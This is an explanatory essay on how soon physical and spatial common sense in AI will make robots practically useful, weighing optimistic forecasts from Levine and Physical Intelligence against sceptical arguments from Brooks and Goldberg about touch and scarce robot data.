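# How soon physical and spatial common sense in AI will make robots useful, and how past robotics forecasts have fared

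## What physical common sense is, and what would count as practical impact

Clearing a table takes a person a few minutes and little thought, but it draws on a lot of knowledge. A wine glass, unlike a steel fork, breaks if it knocks against a pan. A full cup has to stay level. Most mugs don't nest the way bowls do, and a stack of plates falls if the bottom one is pulled out. The salad bowl will fit in the dishwasher only if something else comes out first.

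Physical common sense is everyday knowledge of how objects behave (support, weight, containment, breakage, flow). Spatial reasoning is the ability to work out where things are, how they fit together and how they look from another viewpoint. *Multimodal Spatial Reasoning in the Large Model Era* (Zheng, Dongfang and colleagues, 2025) sorts it into ten kinds, from locating and tracking an object to judging volumes and planning a route. A robot needs to reason in both ways about a scene in which it must also act, which roboticists call embodied reasoning. Most of the difficulty in clearing a table lies in manipulation, meaning the handling of objects, rather than in getting to the sink.

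AI systems now have a fair amount of this knowledge, at least when answering questions about it. People disagree about how soon it will make robots useful outside the laboratory. Some expect broadly useful robots within a few years, some expect to wait more than a decade, and others expect gains in factories and warehouses well before homes. How much they really disagree depends on what a robot needs besides knowledge and on what each of them means by "useful".

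### Why researchers stopped writing the knowledge down

The idea of giving a machine common sense is nearly as old as AI. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, presented it at a symposium in Teddington, England, which a progress report by McCarthy and Minsky dates to November 1958. The published paper, *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), defines a program as having common sense if it works out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it knows and what it is told. McCarthy called his proposed program the advice taker because a person would improve its behaviour by telling it facts, without rewriting its code.

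His worked example was a trip to the airport. The program holds facts such as "I am at my desk", "the desk is at home" and "the car is at home", along with rules about where a person can walk and where a car can drive. From sixteen such premises, it derives a plan to walk to the car and then drive to the airport. It leaves out everything that would be difficult for a robot. Walking is one word in a formula, and nothing in the program deals with stairs or door handles. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel responded that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas" and objected to the assumption that a carelessly specified program could carry out difficult tasks.

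Patrick Hayes, another AI researcher, took up the physical part of the problem in 1978. His "Naive Physics Manifesto" called for a formal theory, preferably in logic, of what ordinary people know about the physical world. The theory would cover the whole range of everyday phenomena in reasonable detail, within one framework, and with many facts for each concept. Hayes wanted to put off building programs that used the theory until it was largely complete. He sorted the knowledge into clusters such as support, shape and liquids, wrote a long study of liquids himself, and proposed that a committee divide up the rest. The committee never met, and very few researchers went on to do this kind of work.

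One obstacle was the quantity of knowledge. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, pointed out that each new fact can interact with all the others, so a program full of the details of daily life would face too many combinations to handle. The rule "stack the bowls" needs exceptions for a bowl with soup in it, a bowl with a spoon standing in it, and a stack too tall for the shelf. A project called Cyc was trying to write a database of such facts anyway, and its builders expected to need more than a hundred million logical sentences.

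Written rules also failed easily. Narayanan (2026) observes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that reasoning with hand-written symbols works well in closed domains like chess, where the rules are complete, but quickly goes wrong on real-world problems. Much physical knowledge is also never put into words. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), a post by the San Francisco robotics company Physical Intelligence, compares programming a robot to explaining how to play the violin, since a student given an expert's instructions still has to practise.

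Learning from examples offered a way around these problems. Around 2012, deep learning, in which a large network of adjustable numbers picks up patterns from data, sharply improved the recognition of objects in images. Language models trained on web text later picked up many of the facts that Hayes wanted someone to write out. Such a model can state that a full cup spills when it tips, even though no programmer entered that rule, but being able to state this is not enough to let it carry the cup.

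### Moravec's paradox

The gap between stating and doing is called Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He wrote in 1988 that computers reach adult level on intelligence tests fairly easily, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old is difficult or impossible. The paradox is based on experience from the early 1970s, when laboratories first attached cameras and arms to their computers. By his account, programs for pure reasoning did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. Moravec attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while people have been reasoning abstractly for perhaps a hundred thousand, so the older skills are much more refined than they feel.

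People in robotics still repeat the observation. At a Fortune conference in December 2025, speakers warned that many robots that could do a backflip still struggled to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water (Fortune, 2025).

Narayanan rejects the paradox as a guide to the future. He argues that nobody has tested it, and that a fair test would compare how hard a sample of all tasks is for people and for machines. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, like measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, like predicting stock prices. Leaving those out makes the remaining tasks seem to follow a rule. He adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning arrived and people stopped mentioning it.

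That is a good reason not to assume robotics will always be hard. But it doesn't refute the historical observation or explain why robots have trailed chess programs for fifty years. Physical Intelligence offers an explanation that is more relevant to timing. The company says the web is full of text and pictures but has almost no record of how to move an arm. Its own test gives this some support. It trained a standard vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and answers in text, to do a set of household chores, and the model completed none of them. A model that had already learned from large amounts of robot data completed about half of its attempts.

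If data are the obstacle, progress depends on how fast people can collect them, and collection is slow. Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models*, explain that a real machine has to perform every recorded movement, that each recording fits one particular robot body, and that mistakes can damage the hardware. DROID, a well-known collection of about 76,000 demonstrations, contains 350 hours of recording, or roughly two weeks if played continuously. Videos of people are plentiful, but a video of someone clearing a table shows where the plates go and omits the motor commands that would make a robot's arm do the same. Many teams therefore gather data by teleoperation, with a person controlling the robot from a distance. They then hope for transfer, which means the robot succeeds with objects, rooms, tasks or robot bodies that were not in the training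 data.

### How a current robot system divides the work

Many current systems use separate models for reasoning and movement. A VLM plans, and a vision-language-action model (VLA), usually a VLM with further training on robot data, outputs the movements. Some systems add a world model, which predicts what the scene will look like after an action. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Physical Intelligence that pairs a VLM with a VLA for tasks such as tidying a table.

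Suppose someone tells such a robot to clear the table, but to take people's dishes only if they have finished eating. Software turns the speech into text. The VLM receives the text and the latest pictures from cameras on the robot's body and wrists, then outputs a short command such as "pick up the white plate". This step requires much of the robot's common sense. The pictures show a plate with the knife and fork laid together, next to a glass that is still full, and the VLM has to take both into account to give a sensible command.

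The VLA then takes the camera pictures, the short command and the current positions of the robot's joints, and outputs an "action chunk", a brief run of movements for the arms and grippers. In a simplified version of Shi and colleagues' notation, the planner is a probability distribution p(c | I, L) over commands c, given images I and the person's instruction L. The VLA is a distribution p(A | I, c, q) over action chunks A, given the images, the command and the joint positions q. The second formula does not include L, so if the command leaves out that the neighbouring glass is full, the VLA must rely on the pictures alone for that information.

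Even a sensible command leaves out much of how to carry it out. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later system from the same company, gives the example of "open the fridge door", which doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle. The system fills in such details with a world model, which takes the current camera images and the command and generates pictures of how the scene should look a moment later. For the table, these might show the gripper already closed on the rim of the plate. The VLA receives the pictures along with the command and, in this system, the overall task. The world model started out as a general image generator, so it adds knowledge from web images and videos that no robot recorded.

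The robot carries out the movements, the cameras take new images, and the VLA produces the next chunk of movements. In *Hi Robot*, the VLM runs again once a second, or immediately if somebody speaks. If a diner says "that's not trash" as the gripper reaches for a folded napkin, the VLM can use the images to work out what "that" refers to and issue a different command.

Google DeepMind's robot models of July 2026 use the same design. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a VLM, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that plans the steps and a VLA, Gemini Robotics 2, that moves the robot. Told to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf, a humanoid robot walked to the table, picked up the can, carried it to the shelves and placed it in the bin. The planner also checks the work by monitoring live video for spills, slips and the moment to stop pouring.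 *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), which describes this monitoring, lists knowing when a task is done among the hardest problems in robotics.

Other designs, such as world-action models, merge the parts by predicting future video frames and the robot's movements together. *SVA-WAM* (2026) tests one on clearing a table, where the robot puts plates on a rack, sets cups upside down and stacks bowls. A person given that instruction would first check that the cups were empty. The *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) has a messier table, with utensils, leftover food and a take-away box, and the robot must drive from one end of the workspace to the other to finish.

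A robot with separate models can fail because the VLM issued the wrong command or because the VLA carried out the right command badly. Better reasoning fixes wrong commands but does much less to stop a plate from slipping out of the gripper, so how much robots gain from smarter planners will depend on how often each kind of failure happens.

### What a forecast may date

Most people are interested in practical impact, meaning paid, repeated work that robots do without a person watching each one. Forecasts often give a date for a different event. Forecasters can choose from at least four events, and many years can separate them.

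A laboratory demonstration shows that a robot can do a task at least some of the time, in conditions its builders set up. Physical Intelligence, for example, tested its robots on chores that the roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed as a "Robot Olympics", such as using a key, washing a greasy pan and turning a sock inside out. The robots managed the top-level task in three of the five categories, and most tasks needed under nine hours of new data. Holson told Scientific American that getting through almost all of the challenges in three months was "wild", and that he had underestimated robots with cameras and simple grippers. But the average success rate was 52%, which is too low for a household appliance.

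In a pilot, a customer tries robots on real work for a limited time, usually with engineers nearby. The figure to look for is the intervention rate, which is how often a person must help the robot per hour, task or mile. Help by teleoperation counts, even if the helper is in another building. Google DeepMind's July release had not gone much beyond this stage. Any developer could use the planning model, but Parada says only early-access partners could get the VLA.

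A paid product has to do the job reliably and cheaply enough that customers keep paying. Robots reached this point long ago in a few narrow jobs. In 1991, Moravec listed spray painting, spot welding and electronics assembly. Open-ended chores require much more reliability than a demonstration does. If a robot handles each object correctly 99 times in 100, and its errors are independent, it will still get something wrong on nearly one in five tables with twenty objects.

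Wide adoption means a large share of the homes or businesses that could use the robot have one. This can take decades even when the technology works. Narayanan notes that electric power took forty years to replace steam in factories, and that the self-driving car company Waymo began testing on public roads more than fifteen years ago.

Suppose two engineers, Maria and Tom, are asked when robots will wash greasy pans. Maria says 2025, because she is thinking of the Physical Intelligence robot that scrubbed a greasy pan with water and a sponge in a demonstration published in December 2025. Tom says 2040, because he is thinking of the year when one household in ten will own a machine that washes the pans unattended every evening. They could agree on both dates, since their answers differ in what they count as washing pans rather than in how optimistic they are.

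To find out whether they disagree, Maria and Tom would need resolution criteria, the written conditions under which a forecast counts as right or wrong. They might ask whether, by the end of 2032, at least a thousand households will be paying for a robot that washes their pans on most days and needs human help less than once a week. If Maria puts the chance at 70% and Tom at 10%, they disagree, probably about how fast a robot can go from succeeding half the time to almost never failing.

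## The case for broadly useful robots within a few years

In 2025, Sergey Levine saw about an even chance that robots would be running households by 2030. Levine is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, the company whose robot scrubbed the greasy pan. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him for a date in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine first described the job. A person would tell the robot to have dinner ready at six, do the laundry on Saturdays and check in every Monday about the shopping, and the robot would keep doing this for six months or a year. When Patel pressed him, Levine said getting there would probably take less than ten years, and then that "five is a good median".

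His estimate assumed a bit of luck and no big setbacks, and a few research questions were still open. He thought robots needed the right combination of known ideas rather than fundamentally new ones, though he added that finding that combination can be just as difficult. He also declined to guess what share of all physical work robots would be doing in five years, so his estimate covers when a robot will be able to do the job, not how many homes will have one. He hoped that a robot that does a single job people really want done was only a year or two away.

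The Economist has since taken a similar view. Its briefing *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026), published on 26 November, has a subtitle suggesting that they may go first into homes. Four days later, another Economist article appeared in Croatian translation as *Pripremite se, stižu roboti. Sve će se promijeniti* (2026), or "Get ready, the robots are coming. Everything will change". According to its subheading, any discussion of AI's effect on the economy is incomplete unless general-purpose robots have an important place in it.

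The argument for expecting broadly useful robots soon has four steps. Models trained on many tasks and many kinds of robot now match or beat models built for one job. They can also combine skills they learned separately, so their abilities grow faster than the data people collect for them. Once robots are good enough to work for customers, that work produces more data, which improves the robots. And if AI speeds up AI research, it will speed up robotics too. The evidence for the first two steps is much better than for the last two.

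### One model for many jobs

In an interview for TWIML AI's *The Robots are Coming*, Levine complained that every new use for a robot has required its own company or research laboratory. A team that taught a robot to fold boxes could do little to help a team that wanted one to load a dishwasher. With a general model, the second team could start with a robot that can already grasp, lift and put down most things, and teach it only what is specific to dishwashers.

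A test from April 2025 shows that a robot can gain a lot from other robots' data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes a model that controlled mobile robots in homes it had never seen, where they put dishes in the sink, made beds and picked things off bedroom floors. Only about 400 hours of the training data came from the same kind of mobile robot. The rest included recordings from other robots, pictures and text from the web, and sessions in which a person talked a robot through a chore.

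To find out which data mattered, the company trained more versions of the model, leaving some of the data out of each. It then measured the average success rate over the steps of a task. In the test with unfamiliar objects, the robot had to move the object named in the instruction into a drawer.

| Training data | Success, familiar objects | Success, unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
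| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without the older data from other types of robot | 67% | 49% |
| Without stationary robots recorded in many homes | 57% | 31% |

Recordings from stationary robots helped a mobile robot more than anything else in the table, which is good evidence for training one model on many machines. Web data made almost no difference with familiar objects but added 20 percentage points with unfamiliar ones. The company says web data helps the robot recognise kinds of object missing from its own data. General knowledge was therefore useful, but recognising an object is a narrower ability than knowing how to handle it.

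Physical Intelligence also varied the number of homes and other places in the training data. With data from about 100 places, the model did roughly as well in the test homes as a version trained in those homes. This is encouraging for companies that want to sell household robots, because they can record in 100 homes but not in every customer's. The chores, however, stayed the same from home to home. The company wrote that it aimed to get existing skills to work in new places, not to add new skills or much dexterity, and that the model still often made mistakes in its decisions and movements.

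A year later the company compared a single general model, π0.7, with specialist models it had previously trained to fold laundry, make espresso and build cardboard boxes. Each specialist had practised its job by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever leads to success. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 matched the specialists' success rates on these jobs and got more done per hour when building boxes and folding mixed laundry.

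Part of the reason is how the company labelled its data. The labels on each recording can include how long the attempt took, how good it was on a scale from one to five, and where the robot made a mistake. The model can then learn from clumsy and failed attempts without imitating them, because at run time the operators ask for quality five and no mistakes. The researchers tested this by training eight versions of the model on laundry recordings. Four used labelled data from the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the recordings, and four used the same sets without labels. The model kept improving as worse recordings were added with labels, but adding data without labels could make it worse.

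π0.7's performance is partly due to the specialists, though. Its training data included recordings of the earlier models at work, including some from the specialists' practice sessions. When the researchers left out everything that robots had recorded while acting on their own in tests, π0.7 did worse on all of these jobs. So the experiment shows that one model can learn the skills of several specialists and match them, but not that a company could have skipped training the specialists.

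Another company, Generalist AI, has evidence that a broadly trained model can learn a new job from little robot data. Its GEN-1 model, released in April 2026, needs about an hour of such data for each new task. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on certain tasks, up from about 64% for the previous model, and worked up to three times faster. Generalist AI published videos of its robots repeating dexterous tasks for hours, hundreds of times in a row. With an earlier model, GEN-0, the company found that performance on every task it tracked improved together as training increased.

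Physical Intelligence's robots also needed little new data for the harder chores of the Robot Olympics, but they succeeded only about half the time. Both results support the idea that broad training helps robots learn new jobs quickly. Robots have first become highly reliable at simple, repetitive jobs, but many household jobs are harder and more varied.

### Whether skills recombine

Patel raised a difficulty with the household forecast. A barista spends only part of the day making coffee and much of it restocking, fixing the machine and walking between the counter and the till. If a robot needs thousands of recordings for each of these small tasks, automating even one job completely will take a very long time, and general models will make the work only somewhat cheaper.

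Levine answers that models don't need to be trained on every task. He gives the example of asking a language model for a recipe in the International Phonetic Alphabet, the symbols dictionaries use to show pronunciation. People almost never write anything longer than a word in this alphabet, but the model will still write the recipe by combining what it has learned about recipes and the alphabet. Researchers call this compositional generalization.

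Much of the case depends on whether robots can combine actions and objects they learned separately. Suppose a robot learns 50 actions, such as wiping and pouring, and learns to handle 200 objects. If it can combine them freely, data on 250 things gives it up to 10,000 pairings. Many of those would be useless, such as folding a spoon, but the robot could perform the useful ones without more data. If it can't combine them, somebody has to record each useful pairing separately.

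Levine had seen signs of this by accident. One of his company's laundry robots picked up two T-shirts instead of one, started folding, found the second shirt in the way and threw it back in the bin. When a shopping bag tipped over while another robot was loading it, the robot stood it up again. Nobody had set out to collect data for either situation. But Levine admitted that somebody had probably picked up a fallen bag at some point during data collection, so it is unclear whether the robots combined skills or repeated one.

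The shirt-folding test of π0.7 was more careful. The company had recorded most of its folding data on a small, light robot with two arms. It then tested the model on a pair of UR5e arms, longer and much heavier industrial machines for which it had no laundry data. For comparison, Ai and colleagues recruited ten experienced teleoperators who had averaged 375 hours of controlling robots but had never tried to fold a shirt with these arms. The people succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%. With the large arms, π0.7 grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits their shape better than the usual technique on the small robot, where people tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table.

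This is strong evidence that a skill can move from one robot body to another. If the result holds for other skills, companies can collect data on cheap, light robots and use it on expensive ones, and a new robot design won't have to start with no data. But the test used shirt folding, which the model had seen many times, so it doesn't show whether the model can do a job that is new to it.

The company tested this with an air fryer, which it had not recorded any robot cooking with. When told only to load a sweet potato into it, a robot running π0.7 made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps ("pick up the sweet potato", "open the air fryer"). The researchers then used the spoken instructions to train the part of the system that issues commands. After that, the robot could do the task alone about as well as it had with a coach,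 and nobody had needed to teleoperate it.

The wording of instructions can greatly affect how often a robot succeeds. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, the researcher Lucy Shi describes an early air-fryer experiment that succeeded 5% of the time. She and her colleagues spent about half an hour improving their explanation of the task, and the success rate rose to 95%. The model's movements were evidently already good enough, and the problem was the instructions. This supports the optimistic case, because better instructions are much easier to produce than new recordings, and a good planning model might write them itself. In this experiment, however, people found the better wording after seeing the robot fail. Levine said in the same article that you could not yet tell the robot to go and make some toast without walking it through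 the steps.

There is also some doubt about how new the task was. Ai and colleagues searched their training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, as well as related material in DROID, the public collection of demonstrations. They thought these looked quite different from what their robot did. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID clip an arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to doing the same with a sweet potato. The researchers accept that nobody can say for certain which tasks are new to a model with so much training data, but add that in practice it makes no difference whether the robot generalizes or remixes what it has seen.

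For a forecast, it matters whether a model can work out an unfamiliar appliance from general knowledge of drawers, baskets and buttons or needs to have seen something very similar, even though this makes no difference to the owner of an air fryer. A model that can apply general knowledge will cope with thousands of appliances that nobody has recorded, while one that needs similar examples will improve only as fast as people record them.

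In a less publicised but more directly relevant experiment, the same team trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied 20% of their robot data and another without a random 20%, so that both had the same amount. They then tested both on short tasks for which they had collected no data. The version without the most varied data did much worse than the other, which did well. Variety in the training data therefore helps robots with new tasks in a way that quantity alone doesn't. But the team tested only one reduction in variety, and they would need to test several to show whether abilities grow faster than the data, as the argument requires.

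Performance still drops when the task is new. Ai and colleagues put π0.7's success rate at over 90% on many tasks seen in training, and at 60–80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. They coached the robot on long kitchen tasks that took up to five minutes, whereas the housekeeper Levine imagines would work for six months after one set of instructions.

Generalist AI's next model, GEN-1.5, came out later in 2026 and is the strongest evidence so far that robots need less and less data to learn new skills. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a robot that learns a task from a single example, with no further training. A person demonstrates the task once with a pair of hand-held grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds. The recording goes into the model's short-term input, and the robot tries the same task with the objects in different places. According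 to gmagazine, it succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten tasks. After ten small training updates on five minutes of data for each task, the average was 83%.

*Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), describes a test of the GEN-1.5 model in which a robot had to improvise. Researchers taught the robot to sweep blocks off a table into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana flat against the table and swept with it. When they gave it a dustpan instead, it stopped sweeping, pushed the blocks onto the dustpan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. Nobody had taught it to use either object for this job. Ted Xiao, a researcher who had worked on Google DeepMind's robot models, called learning from one demonstration the field's "holy grail" and said GEN-1.5 was the best attempt at it yet.

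The banana is better evidence of recombination than the air fryer, because there are probably few recordings of people sweeping with bananas. The robot had to use the banana's shape and the purpose of the task, and the dustpan required a different plan. Generalist AI compares the demonstration to reminding the model of something it can almost do already. That seems fair, because a few seconds of video can't teach a robot how to grasp, so that skill has to come from earlier training. GeekPark reports that the company had trained even its previous model on more than 500,000 hours of data, over a thousand times as much as DROID contains. Generalist AI notes that the tasks were short and simple.

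Scores on shared benchmarks are lower. On 1 December 2026, 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* reported that a model from the Chinese company Manifold AI had taken first place on the main leaderboard for simulated tasks in RoboDojo, a test for robot models. Its average success rate was 36%, ahead of entries from Nvidia and OpenAI. Simulated robots can fail for reasons that don't affect real ones, so the score doesn't invalidate the results above, but it suggests that the best models remain far from reliable when their developers don't choose the tasks.

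### Learning on the job

Levine puts more weight on when useful robots start to improve themselves than on when they are finished. In this process, which he calls the flywheel, a company gives a robot a narrow job that it can already do well enough, such as making coffee. The robot's successes and failures become training data, the next version can do more, and customers trust it with larger jobs, until eventually it runs the whole coffee shop. He expects robots to progress as AI coding tools did, which began by finishing a few lines of code and later took on much larger tasks.

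He gives several reasons to think physical work is well suited to this. Mistakes such as a badly folded T-shirt are easy to see, whereas a person who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. People working beside a robot want it to succeed, so they have a reason to help and correct it, and they can teach it by talking. While building π0.5, his team found that once a robot was fairly competent, telling it "put the cup in the sink" at the right moment gave it useful training data.

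Patel objected that language models already have a vast number of users, yet there is no obvious flywheel in which that use improves the models. Levine replied that there is one, but companies run it by hand, studying how people use their models and adjusting them accordingly. He thought an automatic version was close. His company's robot data was between a hundredth and a tenth of the data that goes into models of images and text, and he couldn't say how much a capable household robot would need. He thought it more useful to ask how much data robots need to start paid work, because they can collect the rest there.

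The natural objection is that driverless cars took more than a decade to reach ordinary customers after Google started its project in 2009. Levine accepts that handling objects is in some ways much harder than driving, but he argues that 2025 was a better starting point than 2009 because software now recognises its surroundings far more reliably. Modern models also have some common sense. A vision-language model shown a slippery-floor sign can work out what might happen to someone who walks past it, which no car could have done in 2009. Finally, most mistakes with dishes do little harm, which is why people let children learn to wash up without close supervision but would never let them learn to drive that way.

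If a mistake does little harm and the robot notices it, the robot can try again. A robot that succeeds on 80% of its attempts will fail three times in a row less than 1% of the time, provided the attempts are independent. Retries could therefore raise the success rates of today's models to a level a household might accept. Often the attempts won't be independent, though, because a robot that misjudges a slippery handle once is likely to misjudge it again. Retrying also can't fix a broken glass. The strength of Levine's argument therefore depends on how many household mistakes a robot can undo, which none of these experiments measured.

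The flywheel has the least evidence of any part of the case. The closest thing to a test is that π0.7 improved when its training included recordings of earlier models acting on their own. This shows that robots can produce useful training data, and the labelling experiment suggests that even poor recordings will help. But those recordings came from the company's own tests, in which engineers chose the tasks and people labelled the mistakes. Data from customers' homes or warehouses would be messier, and using it would require permission.

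Physical Intelligence has started letting other companies, including Actor, an early partner, use its models. In October 2026, its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets outside developers upload recordings from their own robots, train the company's latest model further on them and run the result over the internet. This further training improves the robots of the customer who supplied the data. For wider use to keep producing better models, the data would also have to improve the general model that every customer starts from.

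Levine's hope of seeing a robot do something useful within a year or two looks reasonable so far, since partners are already trying Physical Intelligence's models on real jobs. But the company had no revenue yet as of late October, according to Dina (2026) in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*. Investors were discussing a valuation of about $20 billion, based on what they expect the robots to do later.

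Humanoid robots are mostly at the same stage. About 60% of them collect data, are used for research or entertain people, according to Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Economist. Those collecting data may speed up the flywheel, but somebody has to pay for their time. Levine instead wants robots to produce data as a by-product of work that customers pay for.

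### If AI speeds up AI research

The remaining reason to expect robots soon is that robotics now uses the same technology as the rest of AI. For the VLM inside its robots, Levine's company started with Gemma, a model that Google gives away, and added a part that produces movements. This struck Patel, who had assumed that robotics and language models were separate fields. Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026) describes how the video-generation company Runway went further in October 2026, turning its general video models into one that controls robots.

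Roboticists therefore benefit whenever somebody improves a general model, even if that person doesn't work on robots. If AI systems do more of the work of improving these models, robots should improve too. AI could also do much of robotics research directly, such as writing training code, labelling recordings and choosing the next experiment. As a small example, Shi's team spent half an hour rewording the air-fryer instructions. A language model could write hundreds of wordings, although a robot would still have to test each one.

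Progress can be quick even without this. When Patel visited Physical Intelligence in 2025, he was surprised that its model could remember only about the last second of what it had seen. Levine thought other problems were more urgent. By March 2026, according to the company, its researchers had added a memory that let robots carry out tasks lasting more than ten minutes. The earlier limit had seemed serious, though ten minutes is still very short for a housekeeper.

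None of the experiments on π0.5, π0.7 or the GEN models tests whether faster AI research makes robots arrive sooner, and some of the work can't go much faster. Faster software research doesn't shorten the time a robot needs to fold a shirt, so trials on real machines remain slow unless companies buy more machines or rely on simulation. Hardware development is slower still. Life.ru reports that Reflex Robotics wants its robots' joints to survive 20 million bends so that they last long enough for housework. Even if an AI system could design a better joint in an afternoon, a test rig bending it once a second, day and night, would need about 230 days to reach 20 million bends. Engineers can shorten that only by bending the joint faster than a robot would in use.

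## The case that broadly useful robots are more than a decade away

Rodney Brooks has worked on robots since the 1970s and counts the Roomba vacuum cleaner and a humanoid factory robot called Baxter among his robots. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, he predicted that "the first profitable deployment of humanoid robots even with minimal dexterity" was more than ten years away. That means late 2035 at the earliest, about five years after the date by which Levine gives robots even odds of running a household. Brooks calls the idea that humanoids will be able to take over people's manual jobs within decades "pure fantasy thinking".

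Few others on this side of the argument give a date. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, expects general-purpose robots to become common eventually and hopes to live to see it, but he doesn't say when. The case therefore consists mostly of reasons to expect delay. Robots can barely feel what they handle, they have little data to learn from, and new machines spread slowly. It is much less clear how many years each adds.

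### Touch

Brooks's most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and lighting a match takes her four times as long. She tries many times to get a match out of the box, fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles to turn the match the right way round. Even with numb fingertips, she could feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, and most robots can sense less than that.

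The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Video shows where a person's fingers go but not what they feel or how hard they press, so someone holding a ripe tomato looks much like someone holding a wooden one. Yet two of the best-known humanoid companies, Figure and Tesla, had announced plans to train their robots on video of people at work.

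Learning from huge amounts of data has beaten careful design before and may do so again, but Brooks argues that in each of the famous successes, people already knew how to record the signal and which parts of it mattered. Before a speech recognition system learns anything, software cuts the sound into frames of perhaps 25 milliseconds and splits each frame into frequency bands, using methods that engineers developed to keep speech intelligible over telephone lines. The networks that transformed image labelling have a structure based on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models learn from writing, which people invented to carry language across time and distance. Nobody has a comparable way to record what a fingertip feels, store it and play it back.

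Robots have done better without touch than this argument suggests. Brooks pointed to the Robot Olympics chores proposed by his colleague Benjie Holson to show how far robots were from human dexterity. Three months later, robots from Physical Intelligence, with only cameras and simple grippers, were succeeding about half the time.

Holson had explained that laundry suits such robots because folding a towel takes little force, a camera can see whether the gripper has hold of the cloth, and an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. Generalist AI has since tested GEN-1.5 on less forgiving tasks, including working zippers, opening jars and pulling money out of a wallet. The model also receives readings from sensors other than cameras, so this doesn't cleanly test cameras alone, but its robots used grippers rather than anything like a human hand.

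Robots may also learn from people's sense of touch. Generalist AI collects its data with "data hands", which *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes as wearable pincers that capture small movements and images. When the wearer feels a box flap resist and pushes a little harder, the data hands record the extra push. Generalist AI says teleoperators move more slowly and less fluidly, partly because they get no force feedback. A model could learn many of these adjustments without touch readings if the images show when to make them.

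Sometimes nothing can substitute for touch. A reader of Brooks's essay brought up a woman who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from most people's, and that factory workers often do what he does when he reaches into an inside pocket of his bag, recognises several objects by feel and pulls out the one he wants. Better cameras would help a robot do this only if they were small enough to fit inside the pocket.

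Adding touch sensors is the natural solution, and researchers have started. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from their own. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements and records what its touch sensors detect. The wearer feels some force at the joints, but the device doesn't stimulate the fingertips. Karcini and colleagues mention RH20T, a dataset of more than 110,000 recordings that include force and sound as well as images. These are useful beginnings, but most of the data that companies are now collecting in bulk doesn't include touch.

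The match videos are also weaker evidence than they look. The woman had relied on touch all her life and lost it only minutes earlier, whereas a robot that never had touch can learn other ways to do the job. She also managed to light the match, though slowly and clumsily. This matters because Brooks, asked whether slow robots might still be useful, said he was questioning whether current methods could learn the tasks at all, not how fast robots would do them.

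The touch argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that robots will soon match people at every manual job, but much less reason to doubt that they could clear tables, fold laundry and pack boxes within a few years. Brooks may not disagree as much as his title suggests. He expects plenty of "humanoid" robots by about 2040, but with wheels instead of legs, one to three arms, and often a two-fingered gripper or suction cups. If a company makes money in 2031 from a wheeled robot with two arms and simple grippers, people could argue about whether his forecast was wrong.

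### The 100,000-year data gap

Another of Brooks's readers pointed out that language models had the whole internet to learn from, and that nothing like it exists for skilled handling. The same reader suggested that enough video might still make up for the lack of touch, because language models mastered language from text alone. Sceptics had said this was impossible because machines had never experienced the things that words refer to.

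Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, estimated the shortage of robot training data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest collection of teleoperated robot data reported at the time held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had gathered in under a year. At one year of data per year, robots would need 100,000 years to match a chatbot's training data. The Robot Report contrasts this with the views of Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, the heads of Tesla and NVIDIA, who expect similar methods to give humanoids the skills of surgeons, factory workers or butlers within a few years. Goldberg repeated the argument in a January 2026 interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

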